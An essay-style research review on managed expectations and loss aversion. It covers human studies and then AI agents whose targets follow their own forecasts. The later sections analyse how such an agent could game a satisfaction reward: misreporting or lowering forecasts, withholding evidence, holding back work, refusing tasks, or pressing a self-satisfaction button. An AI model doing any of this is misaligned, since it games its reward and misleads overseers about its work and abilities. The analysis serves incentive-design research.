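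If expectations act as reference points, people who care most about disappointment have the most to gain from lowering them. Marketing researchers have examined this in a laboratory experiment and a field study of consumers. As they predicted, people whose satisfaction depended heavily on whether a product was better or worse than expected had lower expectations, and perfectionists had higher ones. They also found preliminary evidence that consumers judge a purchase against a third kind of expectation, distinct from what they think will happen and what they think should happen. But because researchers can't assign personality at random, the link between sensitivity to disappointment and low expectations may have another cause. A consumer who has often bought bad products may have become both more sensitive to disappointment and more pessimistic, without lowering her expectations on purpose.

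Psychologists have found that students tend to overestimate their exam results when the results are far off and underestimate them just before receiving them, a pattern called bracing for bad news. More careful thought could explain why students become less optimistic, but not why they end up too pessimistic. Bracing is therefore some evidence that people lower their expectations to protect themselves, as some models of chosen beliefs predict. But anxiety may also make failure easier to imagine as the date approaches, in which case the pessimism is a symptom of anxiety rather than a form of self-protection.

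Low expectations may not bring the relief people hope for. In one experiment, 139 business students chose a target return for an imaginary investment. Instructions that emphasized avoiding mistakes led them to choose lower targets, partly because they wanted to avoid feeling bad later. The experimenters then told all the students that they had just met their targets. Students with low targets were more disappointed, averaging 5.42 on a nine-point scale, compared with 3.14 for those with high targets. When the experimenters reminded students of their targets, the averages fell to 3.04 and 2.18, and the difference was no longer statistically significant.

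This suggests that people may forget a low target and compare their result with the best they could have achieved. But students with low targets also received lower returns, so they had good reason to be less pleased. In Kőszegi and Rabin's model too, someone who expects and gets 4 percent is worse off than someone who expects and gets 12 percent. A better test would give everyone the same return. A target also differs from an expectation, since a student can aim for 4 percent and expect 8.

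### Satisfaction after good and bad outcomes

In *Managed Expectations Theory*, Zeckhauser and Viscusi (2025) treat the two questions as separate hypotheses. The first is that the probability a person gave to an outcome beforehand affects how they feel about it afterwards. Four experiments with a nationally representative sample of more than 1,000 adults strongly supported this hypothesis. More pessimistic expectations made people more satisfied with good outcomes and less dissatisfied with bad ones.

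Kőszegi and Rabin's model makes the same prediction. Take a person with η = 1 and λ = 3 who may win $100:

| Chance she expected | Utility if she wins | Utility if she does not |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 120 | −240 |
| 20% | 180 | −60 |

The lower expectation adds 60 to her utility if she wins and 180 if she does not. The ratio of the second number to the first is λ. The finding that pessimism helps in both cases supports the idea that expectations are a reference point, but pessimism would also help someone who was not loss averse, by the same amount in each case. To learn about loss aversion, researchers would have to compare the sizes of the two effects.

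The second hypothesis is that people know this and deliberately make their estimates more pessimistic than the evidence warrants. Zeckhauser and Viscusi call it a conjecture, and their evidence for it is indirect. Good outcomes that participants described as "likely" occurred far more often than bad outcomes they described the same way. This could mean that they underestimate the chance of good outcomes and overestimate the chance of bad ones. But people may also use the word differently for good and bad outcomes. A doctor might call a dangerous side effect likely at a probability of 20 percent to warn the patient, but would hardly call a cure likely at the same probability. Asking participants for numerical estimates would reduce this ambiguity.

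Zeckhauser and Viscusi also suggest that managed pessimism helps explain why people give too little weight to very probable good events and too much to improbable bad ones, as prospect theory assumes. But pessimism cannot explain why people also give too much weight to improbable good events, such as winning a lottery.

### Applicants who leave out their favourite school

The stakes are much higher in school admissions. Many cities and countries use a method called deferred acceptance to match students to schools or degree programmes. Each student submits a ranked list, and her application goes first to the school at the top. Every school provisionally keeps the applicants with the highest priority, up to its capacity, and rejects the rest. Each rejected student's application then goes to the next school on her list. A school can later drop a student it was keeping if someone with higher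 priority applies. The process ends when no rejected student has another school left on her list.

Under some methods of assigning students to schools, a student who ranks a popular school first and fails to get in has the same chance at her second choice as if she had ranked that second choice first. She therefore can't improve her chances by misstating her preferences. Economists call such methods strategy-proof. Yet many students, especially those with low priority, leave out popular schools they would like to attend or rank them below less attractive ones.

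Researchers usually cannot see an applicant's true preferences, but some admission systems list the same programme with and without a scholarship. Applicants who rank only the version without the scholarship, or rank that version higher, are almost certainly acting against their interest. Researchers have found such applicants in the Israeli match for master's degrees in psychology and in college admissions in Hungary and Australia. The choice often does no harm, because the applicant would not have won the scholarship anyway. It was costly in 2 to 8 percent of the Israeli cases, 12 to 19 percent of the Hungarian cases and 1 to 20 percent of the Australian cases. The average loss in the costly Hungarian cases was $3,000 to $3,500.

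Meisner and von Wangenheim (2022), in *Loss aversion in strategy-proof school-choice mechanisms*, explain this behaviour with CPE. The list a student submits determines her chances at each school, and by the time the results arrive she is used to those chances. Suppose she is sure of a place at her district school but would prefer an elite one. Listing the elite school is then like accepting a free chance of a prize. With η = 1 and λ = 3, she is better off leaving it out if her chance of getting in is below 50 percent.

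These decisions also affect other students. If a strong student stays away for fear of disappointment, a weaker student who is more confident or less loss averse may get the place. In this model, strategy-proof methods still favour students who mind disappointment less, although supporters often argue that these methods protect families who do not know how to apply strategically.

Meisner and von Wangenheim prove that a student can strictly prefer a false list only if it has a particular order. The schools she likes better than the one she lists first must appear from worst to best, and the schools she likes less must appear from best to worst. For example, a student whose true order is A, B, C, D might submit C, B, A, D, but never C, A, B, D. They find that the most common false lists in a laboratory experiment by Shengwu Li fit this rule.

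In 2019 Bnaya Dreyfuss and colleagues independently argued that expectation-based loss aversion can help explain such choices. According to Meisner and von Wangenheim, Dreyfuss's team focused on a single applicant's decision and looked for signs of loss aversion in data from existing experiments.

### Disappointment or confusion

Most researchers have a simpler explanation: applicants misunderstand the method. A student may believe that ranking a school she can't get into wastes her first choice and hurts her chances elsewhere. Some other admission methods do work that way, so the mistake is understandable.

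Some of the evidence fits confusion better than disappointment. Advice and training help at least some applicants to submit their true preferences. In Li's experiment, most false rankings disappeared when participants instead took turns choosing from the options still available, a much easier procedure to understand. But this result does not rule out disappointment, because a participant who chooses from options she is certain to get faces no risk and so has no reason to protect herself from false hope.

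Other evidence is harder to explain by a general lack of understanding. Applicants submit false rankings more often when they expect strong competition, and studies in Hungary and Australia found that more selective admissions lead to more false rankings even after accounting for cognitive ability. In experiments, the same person may rank truthfully with a high priority score and falsely with a low one. Some people still submit false rankings after many rounds of practice. However, the mistaken fear of wasting a first choice would produce much of the same pattern, because it also matters most to applicants with poor chances. Meisner and von Wangenheim think both explanations are relevant.

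Varying the delay before the result could help separate fear of disappointment from misunderstanding of the rules. If applicants learned their match a minute after submitting their lists, they would have little time to get used to the hope of an elite school, so fear of disappointment should affect their rankings less. A misunderstanding of the rules should have the same effect whatever the delay. Researchers could also surprise applicants who left out an elite school by offering them a place there. Applicants who feared disappointment would accept because the offer carries no risk, and confused applicants would accept too, but those who disliked the school would refuse. This second test therefore distinguishes fear of disappointment only from dislike of the school.

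### Managed beliefs, honest updating and modesty

When a student's forecast of her exam mark falls from 75 to 60 as the results approach, there are at least three possible reasons. She may have learned something that makes a low mark more likely. She may still expect 75 but say 60 to avoid looking foolish. Or she may have lowered her expectation to protect herself. Only in the last case is she managing what she expects, and the three explanations predict different responses to changes in an experiment:

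| Change in the experiment | Honest updating | Modesty | Managed expectation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her forecast is private and earns a bonus if it is accurate | No change | Forecast rises | Forecast stays low unless the bonus outweighs the comfort |
| The results will arrive sooner, but she learns nothing new | No change | Forecast may fall | Forecast falls |
| Other people will see her mark, but she never will | No change | Forecast stays low | Forecast rises |

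In the first test, a student who earns money for correctly predicting a low mark is partly insured against getting one, so she may predict it even if she expects to do well. Small payments would reduce this problem, but they would also give her little reason to abandon a comforting belief. The third test avoids the problem because it involves no payment. It also separates modesty from self-protection directly, since the student can be embarrassed by her mark but cannot be disappointed by it.

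If students only respond honestly to what they learn, their forecasts should also be right on average at every date. Forecasts that are too low on average just before the results arrive are therefore evidence against honest updating, unless the exam was unexpectedly easy.

Even if a student passed all these tests for managing her expectations, she might not be doing it deliberately. Her beliefs could fall automatically, as some models of chosen beliefs assume. A choice that changes what she can reasonably expect is better evidence of intention. An applicant is acting deliberately if she can correctly explain how the admission method works but still leaves out her favorite school because she doesn't want to get her hopes up.

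## AI agents whose aspiration follows their own forecasts

An applicant who fears disappointment can change her expectations only indirectly. An AI system's forecast may be a number it calculates and stores, and a designer may use that number to set the system's aspiration. Changing the forecast could then be easy, but whether the system gains from it depends on what the designer rewards.

### A stopping rule or an objective

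Suppose an AI agent looks for a supplier and accepts the first offer that reaches its aspiration. If the aspiration falls from 80 to 20, the agent stops sooner and will probably accept a worse offer. It gains nothing from this, because the rule doesn't reward it for reaching its aspiration. A forecast that is too low can harm the agent's work, but only as any other error can.

Now suppose that developers train the agent to maximise its satisfaction, which they define as the outcome minus the forecast. Compare two policies:

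| Policy | Forecast | Outcome | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate forecast | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Low forecast | 5 | 8 | 3 |

Training on the outcome favours the accurate policy, while training on satisfaction favours the low forecast, even though the agent then achieves less. Training on satisfaction does not directly reward bad work, since a forecast of 5 with an outcome of 10 would score even higher on satisfaction. The work gets worse when lowering the forecast also lowers the outcome.

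The agent's program does not always show whether its aspiration is only a stopping rule or also an objective. If developers give the supplier-seeking agent one point each time it reaches its aspiration, reaching it becomes an objective, and the agent can earn points faster by lowering its aspiration.

Shinriki, Kono and Takahashi (2026), in *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting*, study an agent that uses its aspiration only to choose actions. The agent repeatedly picks one of several actions, each with an unknown chance of giving a reward of 1. For each action, it subtracts the aspiration from the action's average reward so far and multiplies the difference by the action's share of past trials. It then picks the action with the highest result.

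Take two actions that pay 70 and 50 percent of the time, and assume that the agent has already estimated these rates well:

- With an aspiration of 0.6, only the better action is good enough, so the agent settles on it. Satisficing and optimising are then the same.
- With an aspiration of 0.4, both actions are good enough, and the agent favours the one it has tried more. If 80 percent of its trials went to the worse action, that action scores 0.08 and the better one 0.06, so it stays with the worse one.
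- With an aspiration of 0.9, neither action is good enough. The agent keeps returning to whichever it has neglected, and a third of its trials go to the worse action indefinitely.

An aspiration that is too low reduces the reward this agent earns, with no compensating benefit. *Neural Risk-sensitive Satisficing in Contextual Bandits* (2025) describes a related measure, subjective regret, which adds up how far rewards fall short of the aspiration. Unlike ordinary regret, which compares the agent's choices with the best possible ones, subjective regret uses only numbers the agent can observe. This makes it a convenient internal guide, but a poor training objective for an agent that could set its own aspiration, because the agent could reduce its regret by aiming lower. With an aspiration of 0, for example, the action that is rewarded half the time would have a subjective regret of −0.5 per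 trial.

### When an incentive can exist

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) give a general test for incentives of this kind in *Agent Incentives*. They represent a decision problem as a causal influence diagram, which has a node for the agent's decision, one or more nodes for its utility, and arrows from each variable to the variables it affects. An agent has an instrumental control incentive on a variable if influencing that variable is a means of changing the agent's utility. They prove that a diagram with one decision allows such an incentive if and only if a path of arrows leads from the decision, through the variable, to utility.

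One example is a system that chooses posts to maximise a user's clicks. The posts affect the user's opinions, and the opinions affect the clicks, so the system may have an incentive to change the opinions. The designers could instead reward it for the clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the original user. The posts might still change the user's opinions, but this would no longer affect the reward.

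Applied to forecasts, the test gives these results:

| Design | Path through the forecast | Incentive to influence the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| The score is the outcome minus a forecast that the agent cannot affect | None from the decision | No |
| The score is the outcome minus a forecast that the agent can affect | Decision → forecast → score | Possible |
| The agent can affect the forecast, but the forecast affects nothing else | None to the score | No |
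| The agent can affect the forecast, which determines when it stops searching, and the score is the outcome | Decision → forecast → stopping point → outcome → score | Possible, but towards the forecast that produces the best outcome |

The last row shows why a path alone does not prove that anything is wrong. An agent that can set its own stopping point and scores well only by finding good offers has an incentive to choose a useful threshold, which may be higher than an honest forecast, like the goal that a planner sets for a doer.

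The diagram also does not show how strong an incentive is. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge this limit and add that a designer must know the causal relationships to draw the diagram. Their definition concerns the best possible policies, but training often produces other policies. Their test covers one decision, but it applies to an agent in training if that decision is the choice of a whole policy.

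### How an agent could change its forecast

The following cases are calculations, not observations, except for one study of self-grading.

The most direct way for an agent to manage its own expectations is to bias its forecast. Developers may use the same process to train an agent's actions and its forecasts. If the reward is the outcome minus the forecast, and training can change the forecast to increase that reward, each unit taken off the forecast adds one unit of reward. Lowering the forecast may be much easier to learn than doing the task better.

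An agent can also bias an honest estimator through its own record. Suppose each period's forecast is simply the previous period's outcome. Over three periods, with outcomes x₁, x₂ and x₃ and an initial forecast f₁, the total satisfaction is

(x₁ − f₁) + (x₂ − x₁) + (x₃ − x₂) = x₃ − f₁.

Good work in the first period raises that period's score and lowers the second period's by the same amount. If good work has any drawback for the agent, its best strategy is to do none until the last period. Economists call a similar problem the ratchet effect, in which a factory manager holds back output because a good year would raise next year's quota.

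An agent can gain by withholding evidence only if the forecaster doesn't account for what is missing. Suppose a task is equally likely to be easy, with an outcome of 10, or hard, with an outcome of 4. Without more evidence, an accurate forecast is 7. The agent can run a trial that reveals which it is. If the agent reports every result, the forecast is always right and its satisfaction, the outcome minus the forecast, is zero. If it reports only bad results, the forecast stays at 7 when the task is easy, so its satisfaction is 3 half the time. But a forecaster that accounts for this selective reporting will treat a missing result as a sign of an easy task and forecast 10.

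If the forecaster reasons correctly, its forecasts average 7 whatever evidence the agent collects, so the agent cannot lower that average. Loss aversion can still make the agent avoid partial news, because downward revisions weigh more than equal upward ones. A person who hides good news from herself has to forget that she did so. In an AI system, one component may gather evidence while another makes forecasts, and the second may never receive a record of what the first left out.

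An agent can make a low forecast true by giving up options. Suppose it achieves 10 with some software and 5 without it. If it permanently deletes the software, an accurate forecast falls to 5, but the outcome falls too, so satisfaction remains zero. The agent gains if it can reinstall the software after the forecast is final, because it then achieves 10 against a forecast of 5. Permanently giving up an option can also benefit the agent if the option was risky and losses count more than gains, as with the person who refuses a 40 percent chance of a prize.

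Misreporting probably has the fewest drawbacks of any method. A student can't lower their reference point just by talking gloomily, but an AI system may be able to lower its own by reporting a low forecast, if the designer calculates the aspiration from the reported forecast. The system can then plan with an accurate forecast of 10 and report 5. Since it does not act on the number it reports, it avoids the bad decisions that false beliefs can lead people to make.

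When high forecasts bring rewards, an agent has an incentive to raise its forecasts instead of lowering them. Suppose an operator gives more computing time to agents that forecast more, so that each extra unit of forecast is worth *a* units to the agent. Suppose also that the agent counts each unit of gain once and each unit of loss three times. The percentile formula for a person who enjoys anticipation then applies, and if *a* is above 3, the agent does best to forecast the highest figure anyone will accept. If its aspiration follows its latest forecast, it could forecast high to obtain the computing time and then lower the forecast before the designer scores the work.

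*Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026) cites work by Africa and Ting, who observed grade inflation when a system's own grades determined its reward. This does not show that systems inflate forecasts, because a grade judges finished work rather than predicting future work. But in both cases, the system supplies a number that the designer intended as information but also used to compute reward.

### Accurate forecasts and predictable failure

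Suppose a designer blocks all these methods, and the agent's forecasts are always accurate. The agent may still behave badly if it cares only about gains and losses relative to those forecasts.

An accurate forecast equals the outcome on average, so average gains and average losses have the same size. Losses count λ times as much, so the agent's average score can never be above zero. It reaches zero whenever the outcome is certain, whatever that outcome is. With η = 1 and λ = 3, and a task worth 100 if it succeeds and nothing if it fails, the scores are:

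| What the agent does | Chance of success | Average gain–loss score |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds for certain | 100% | 0 |
| Makes a good attempt | 90% | −18 |
| Makes a poor attempt | 40% | −48 |
| Refuses the task | 0% | 0 |

The agent would rather refuse the task than attempt it with a 90 percent chance of success. Its forecast that it will fail is perfectly accurate, so testing its forecasting accuracy would not reveal a problem. If the agent were not loss averse, all four rows would be zero and it would have no reason to prefer any of them.

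People in Kőszegi and Rabin's model usually avoid this result because they also value the outcome itself. A designer can do the same by adding the outcome to the agent's score with some weight k. For a chance p of success, the agent then prefers an attempt to a refusal if

k > η(λ − 1)(1 − p).

The agent makes the 90 percent attempt if its weight k is above 0.2. It makes the 40 percent attempt only if k is above 1.2, so an agent with k = 1, the weight in Kőszegi and Rabin's model, refuses it. To make the agent attempt every task that has some chance of success, the designer must set k to at least 2.

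The calculation also assumes that the forecast adjusts to the agent's choice, as in choice-acclimating personal equilibrium (CPE). This reasonably describes training that compares whole policies, each with its own accurate forecast. If the forecast is already fixed when the agent acts, an agent that expected to fail but finds that it can succeed will do so, because success gives it a gain of 100. Predictable failure is then not a personal equilibrium (PE), and the agent cannot accurately expect to fail. The same scoring formula can therefore produce refusal or success, depending on whether the optimisation accounts for the effect of the agent's choice on its forecast.

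### Aspirations that rise with ability

Some researchers favour aspirations because an agent seeking a good enough result may avoid the extreme actions that maximisation can produce. This advantage may disappear if the aspiration follows an accurate forecast.

Suppose offers to the supplier-seeking agent are equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 100, and searching is free. With an aspiration of 50, the agent accepts only offers of at least 50, which average 75. If it adopts each observed average as its new aspiration, its aspiration rises to 75, then 87.5, then about 94. The aspiration approaches 100, and the agent searches for longer each time.

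A cost of searching stops the increase, but at a revealing point. If each offer costs 2 to obtain, an agent that sets its aspiration to its average result, after costs, moves from 50 to 71, then to 78.6 and almost to 80. In general, when offers range from 0 to M and each costs c, it settles at

M − √(2Mc).

A maximiser would also stop at this point. When the aspiration equals what the agent can expect from further search, the agent does best to reject any lower offer and accept any higher one. An agent that starts as a satisficer therefore becomes an optimiser by following its own forecasts.

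| Agent | Range of offers | Cost per offer | Aspiration it settles on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 to 100 | 2 | 80 |
| Searches a hundred times more cheaply | 0 to 100 | 0.02 | 98 |
| Finds better offers | 0 to 200 | 2 | 172 |

An agent that sets its aspiration below its forecast aims lower, but its aspiration still rises with its ability. If the agent aims for half its average result and searching is free, its aspiration settles at a third of the highest possible offer. That is 33 when offers go up to 100 and 67 when they go up to 200.

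Aspirations that begin too high can end at the same place. Shinriki and colleagues show that their choice rule is equivalent to giving each action an estimated value,

(1 − share of trials) × aspiration + share of trials × average reward.

The estimates for neglected actions therefore move towards the aspiration. In the example with an aspiration of 0.9, both estimates settle at about 0.77, although the actions pay 0.7 and 0.5. If the designer made 0.77 the new aspiration and let the shares of trials settle again, the estimates would fall to about 0.71. Repeating the step would bring them to about 0.70, the true value of the better action. Shinriki and colleagues report that adjusting an unattainable aspiration from evidence reduced regret in their simulations. This works if the aim is to find the best action, but a designer who wanted a modest agent would have to base its aspiration on something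 other than its own estimates.

### Aspirations that a user sets

*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent whose user gives it an initial aspiration, which is a set of acceptable average results on one or more measures. For example, the user might ask for a total of ten oranges and apples at no more than one euro each. The agent uses a model of its environment to calculate the results it could achieve from each situation.

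Before acting, the agent shifts its aspiration into the range each action can achieve, shrinking it if it does not fit. It then chooses among the actions at random, with probabilities that keep the overall average acceptable. Suppose the user wants an average of 10. One action can lead to any average from 12 to 20, and another to any from 2 to 6. The agent shifts its aspiration to 12 for the first action and 6 for the second, then takes the first with probability two thirds and the second with probability one third, which gives an average of 10.

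Dima and colleagues prove that this procedure meets any feasible aspiration on average. A request for 10 could therefore lead to an even chance of 0 and 20, unless the agent also uses one of their additional criteria for reducing the variation. The guarantee also depends on the model of the environment. If the first action yields 9 instead of the 12 the model predicts, the average falls to 8, and the agent cannot detect this from the model alone.

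Such an error is not manipulation, because the agent does not maximise satisfaction and so gains nothing from a lower estimate of what is feasible. But Dima and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning could supply the estimates in more complex environments. If the developers then also rewarded the agent for meeting its aspirations, and its training could influence the estimates, its decisions could again affect its reward through its forecasts. This follows from the diagram, but their work does not test it.

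The agent's aspiration also need not grow with its ability. If a better model or more options widened the feasible range to 100, a user who asked for 10 would still get 10. The designers use the remaining freedom to choose among actions for safety, for example by favouring actions that do not put the agent in a position to cause great disorder. A request for "at least 10" is less restrictive because its aspiration initially extends to the maximum, though later shrinking can remove the highest results.

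### Rewards relative to expectations

In *The pursuit of happiness*, Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan (2022) built expectations directly into an agent's reward. Their agents searched small grids for food worth 1. The reward that drove learning, which they call subjective reward, was a weighted sum of three parts:

- the objective reward, r
- the reward minus the agent's current estimate of the action's value, r − Q
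- the reward minus an aspiration level that the designer provided, r − ρ.

Each agent's score was the amount of food it found. In a grid where the food moved every 1,250 steps, agents with only the objective reward averaged 840, agents with only r − Q (reward minus expectation) averaged 1,483, and agents that combined r − Q with the aspiration averaged 2,846. An ordinary agent that stays at the food for a long time comes to value that square at 100, so it is slow to leave when the food moves. Subtracting the expectation keeps the value near 1, so the agent soon leaves the empty square and looks elsewhere.

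The agent learns Q from the subjective reward, so Q is not a true forecast of the food. These agents also don't look for ways to reduce Q. They usually choose the action with the highest Q, and they can change Q only by visiting squares and learning from what they find. The experiments therefore provide evidence that expectation-based rewards can help an agent learn, but little evidence about whether an agent would manipulate its expectations if it could.

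Dubey and colleagues also found that agents with "low expectations" collected a high subjective reward and little food. Here "low expectations" means a low weight on the expectation (a low η), not a low forecast. Their example of a low aspiration is more relevant here. An agent with an aspiration of −0.1 receives a subjective reward of 0.1 for standing on an empty square. They call this agent deluded and expect it would most likely never find the food.

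The researchers avoided such agents by selecting the weights and the aspiration that produced the most food. Selecting for subjective reward instead would have favoured very low aspirations, even though no agent was trying to lower its own.

Their results also suggest that an aspiration should not always rise with success. In a simplified version of a larger grid, reaching the food returned the agent to its starting point, and agents with a fixed aspiration gradually assigned the starting point such a low value that they avoided the food. Lowering the aspiration by 10 percent halfway through raised their average result from 132 to 145. By then the agents were finding food more regularly, so an aspiration based on their own forecasts would probably have risen.

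### A reference point that follows the model

*KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced Kahneman–Tversky Optimization, which uses a reference point, z₀, to train language models. The training data are outputs that people have labelled desirable or undesirable. Each output has an implied reward, the logarithm of the ratio between its probability under the model being trained and its probability under an earlier reference model. Training is designed to put this reward above z₀ for desirable outputs and below it for undesirable ones.

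The reference point, z₀, is the average implied reward of the trained model's own outputs, which is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the trained model and the reference model, so it changes as the trained model changes. Lowering z₀ would make every desirable output look better, and raising it would make every undesirable output look worse, without any improvement in the outputs.

Ethayarajh and colleagues prevent training from exploiting this directly by treating z₀ as a constant when calculating each update to the model, although the updated model will have a different z₀ at the next step. Their stated reason is stable training. The test for a personal equilibrium likewise holds the reference point fixed while comparing the agent's options.

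Calculating the moving reference point, z₀, exactly would be slow, so they estimate it from prompts paired with outputs that belong to other prompts, and replace any negative estimate with zero. In one test, removing z₀ lowered the model's score from 53.5 to 49.5 percent on mathematics problems and from 52.6 to 49.0 percent on difficult reasoning tasks. Including z₀ therefore helped training, but the test does not show what would have happened if training could also have improved its objective by adjusting z₀.

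The analogy with an agent's aspiration is also loose. Here z₀ stands for the standard by which a person judges the outputs. It is part of the training formula and is not used when the finished model answers a question. Later work has kept the basic idea. *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (2025) applies it to diffusion models that generate text, *MR-Align* (2025) draws on it to make reasoning models more factual, and *SLIME* (2026) describes the reference point in the same terms.

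### Agents that can satisfy themselves

Metoyer's experiments come closer to testing what happens when an agent can satisfy itself without doing its task. The agents had to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal in a small grid. They also had three artificial needs, for exploring, picking things up and opening doors. The needs grew over time, and the agents received a reward whenever they reduced them. In some runs, the agents could also press a button that reset all three needs to zero.

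An agent could earn at most 3 × 0.5² = 0.75 per attempt from satisfying its needs, however often it pressed the button, because each of the three needs started at 0.5 and the reward was the reduction in the sum of their squares. Completing the task brought a separate reward of up to 1. Metoyer checked 200 grid layouts and found that in every one, an agent could earn more than 0.75 by completing the task. In settings with the button, the best policy pressed it once or twice and still reached the goal.

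The agents did not learn this policy. With the button, they mastered the task in 2 of 80 training runs, compared with 71 of 80 without it. In another grid task, they succeeded in 0 of 20 runs with the button and 20 of 20 without it. Most agents with a button did not learn to press it skillfully either, and their choices remained close to random. In one comparison, agents trained on the task reward alone succeeded in 11 of 20 runs, while agents with the additional needs and the button, which let them trigger their own satisfaction signal, succeeded in only 1 of 20.

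A causal influence diagram would show the path from the button through the needs to the reward. It would not show how small the benefit of using the button well was, which Metoyer calculated in a simplified grid as at most 0.048 over the best policy without it. It also would not show that the learning process would fail to find a policy that combined the button with the task. Limiting the satisfaction an agent can obtain therefore may not protect the task, even when the best policy still completes it.

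Agents succeeded in only 3 of 20 runs when the penalty for pressing the button was 0.01 per press, but they succeeded in every run when it was 0.1.

Metoyer tested only two small environments with one standard learning method, and checked the 200 layouts only after the experiments. Nine of the study's 23 hypotheses failed. More importantly for agents that follow their own forecasts, the button changed a need rather than a forecast. If an agent's reward were the outcome minus its forecast, a button that lowered the forecast would give it a similar shortcut, but without the limit of 0.75 unless the designer also set a minimum forecast. It would take a separate experiment to find out whether agents would learn to use that button or fail to learn anything, as Metoyer's mostly did.

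## Keeping forecasts honest when they set the target

A designer who turns an AI agent's forecast into its target has the same problem as a Soviet planner. Planners relied on factory managers to tell them what their factories could produce, and paid the managers bonuses for meeting targets, so a manager gained by persuading the planners that her factory could produce very little. Weitzman (1976), in *The New Soviet Incentive Model*, treats this as a separate problem from the ratchet effect, in which a manager holds back output to get a lower target next year.

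The planners could have solved both problems by paying for output alone. But then, as Weitzman points out, they would not have known in advance what each factory would produce. When a factory makes parts for other factories, a shortage can be a disaster, and unplanned extra parts are almost worthless.

Company managers have a similar reason to keep expectations low, because investors compare a company's earnings with what analysts forecast. Huang, Piotroski and Xie (2025), in *Strategic Disclosure and Investor Loss Aversion*, examined 2,893 companies between 2004 and 2022. Shares in companies that beat the analysts' forecast by one cent returned 1.6 percent more on average than shares in those that missed it by one cent. Of the managers' own forecasts that were close to the analysts' forecast, 73 percent were below it, while 72 percent of the earnings that were close to it were above it.

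In one model, investors are loss averse, and a manager can stay silent but cannot lie. She announces very good news and mildly bad news, and withholds mildly good news and very bad news. Announcing mildly bad news lowers investors' expectations enough that the result does not fall just short of them. Investors know that she withholds some news, but when she is silent they cannot tell whether she is withholding news or has none.

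The best direction for a bias can also depend on who hears the forecast. Versano and Trueman (2013), in *Expectations Management*, analyse a manager who guides an analyst both privately and publicly. She gains from biasing her private guidance downward and her public forecast upward. Limiting private communication can weaken her motive for both biases. Most public forecasts in Huang and colleagues' data were below the analysts' forecast, but this does not necessarily contradict the result, because a manager's forecast can be lower than the analysts' and still be higher than what she actually expects.

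### Paying for a higher forecast

Weitzman's article models a Soviet reform of 1971 that rewarded managers for ambitious targets. The planners propose a tentative target and a bonus for meeting it. The manager may then choose a different target, and each unit she adds raises her planned bonus by β. At the end of the year, each unit of output above her target adds α, and each unit below it deducts γ. (These letters stand for rates of pay here, not for the earlier parameters with the same names.) If she forecasts f and produces y, her bonus, apart from a fixed sum, is

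- βf + α(y − f) if she reaches her forecast
- βf − γ(f − y) if she falls short.

The scheme requires α < β < γ. Suppose the rates are 1, 2 and 3, and the manager knows she will produce 100. A forecast of 100 earns her 200, while forecasts of 90 and 110 both earn her 190, so she does best to forecast truthfully.

If her output is uncertain, an extra unit of forecast earns β but costs her α if she turns out to exceed the forecast and γ if she falls short. The percentile formula for chosen beliefs therefore applies, with a payment in place of the pleasure of anticipation. At her best forecast,

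P(y below f) = (β − α)/(γ − α).

With rates of 1, 2 and 3, this is the median. If output is equally likely to be anywhere from 80 to 120, her average bonus is as follows:

| Forecast | With β = 2 | With β = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 80 | 180 | 20 |
| 100 | 190 | −10 |
| 120 | 180 | −60 |

With β = 0, a higher forecast earns her nothing and always lowers her payoff by at least α, so she reports the lowest figure the planners will accept. An AI agent has the same incentive to forecast low if it is scored on its gain or loss relative to its own forecast.

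A designer could copy the scheme by adding 2 to such an agent's score for each unit it forecasts. This would also remove its reason to refuse risky tasks. In the earlier task, worth 100 or nothing, an agent with a 90 percent chance of success does best to forecast 100, and scores 170 on average. With a 40 percent chance, it does best to forecast 0, and scores 40 on average. Both are better than the 0 it would get by refusing. But the forecast of 0 is the median outcome, so a designer who wanted to know the average, which is 40, would have to ask for it in another way.

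The rates determine how cautious the forecast is. If the penalty for a shortfall rises from 3 to 6, the best forecast falls from the median to the 20th percentile. Weitzman suggests that planners set the three rates in proportion to the economic value of a promised unit, an unexpected extra unit and a missing unit. He expects a high penalty to suit raw materials, because a shortage affects every factory that depends on them. A risk-averse manager forecasts less than the formula implies.

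She may also be able to make up a shortfall by working harder. If this costs her 2.5 per unit, she will do it to avoid the deduction of 3, so 2.5 replaces 3 in the formula. Her best forecast is then the 67th percentile of what the factory would have produced without the extra work. She never falls short of this forecast, because she makes up any shortfall with extra work.

### When reports shape next year's terms

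These results assume that the manager cares only about the current year, or that nothing she does now affects her later targets. Suppose instead that each unit she forecasts this year raises next year's tentative target by half a unit, while the bonus attached to that target stays the same. An extra unit of forecast still earns her 2 now but costs 1 next year. Its net value is 1, which is no more than α, so she forecasts the lowest output she thinks possible. If only a quarter of a unit carries over, she forecasts the 25th percentile.

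Next year's target may depend on her output instead. If each unit she produces raises that target by half a unit, her best forecast is still the median. But she has no reason to exceed it, because each extra unit earns her 1 this year and costs her 1 next year. An accurate record of meeting forecasts could therefore hide that she is holding back.

The Soviet rules reduced this problem by fixing the terms for five years. Weitzman thought the problem remained but left it out of his calculations because it was "very messy". Snowberger (1977), in *The New Soviet Incentive Model: Comment*, began to analyse it with a two-period model in which planners adjust their targets to past performance. Weitzman wanted to see how the reform worked before judging it. Grigoriadis states in university lecture slides that letting managers revise their targets did not work in practice, though this is thin evidence.

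An AI designer can commit to the terms more firmly than a planner could, for example by never using an agent's forecasts to set its later targets. But the designer then loses the benefit of a target that adapts to the agent.

### Scoring the forecast for accuracy

A more direct remedy is to reward accuracy. A scoring rule gives a forecaster a score that depends on the forecast and on what happens. It is strictly proper if reporting the true probability, and nothing else, gives the best average score. One example is the Brier score, which penalises a forecaster by the squared difference between the forecast and the result, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. If the true probability is q and the forecast is p, the average penalty is

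(p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The second part does not depend on the forecast, so the best report is q.

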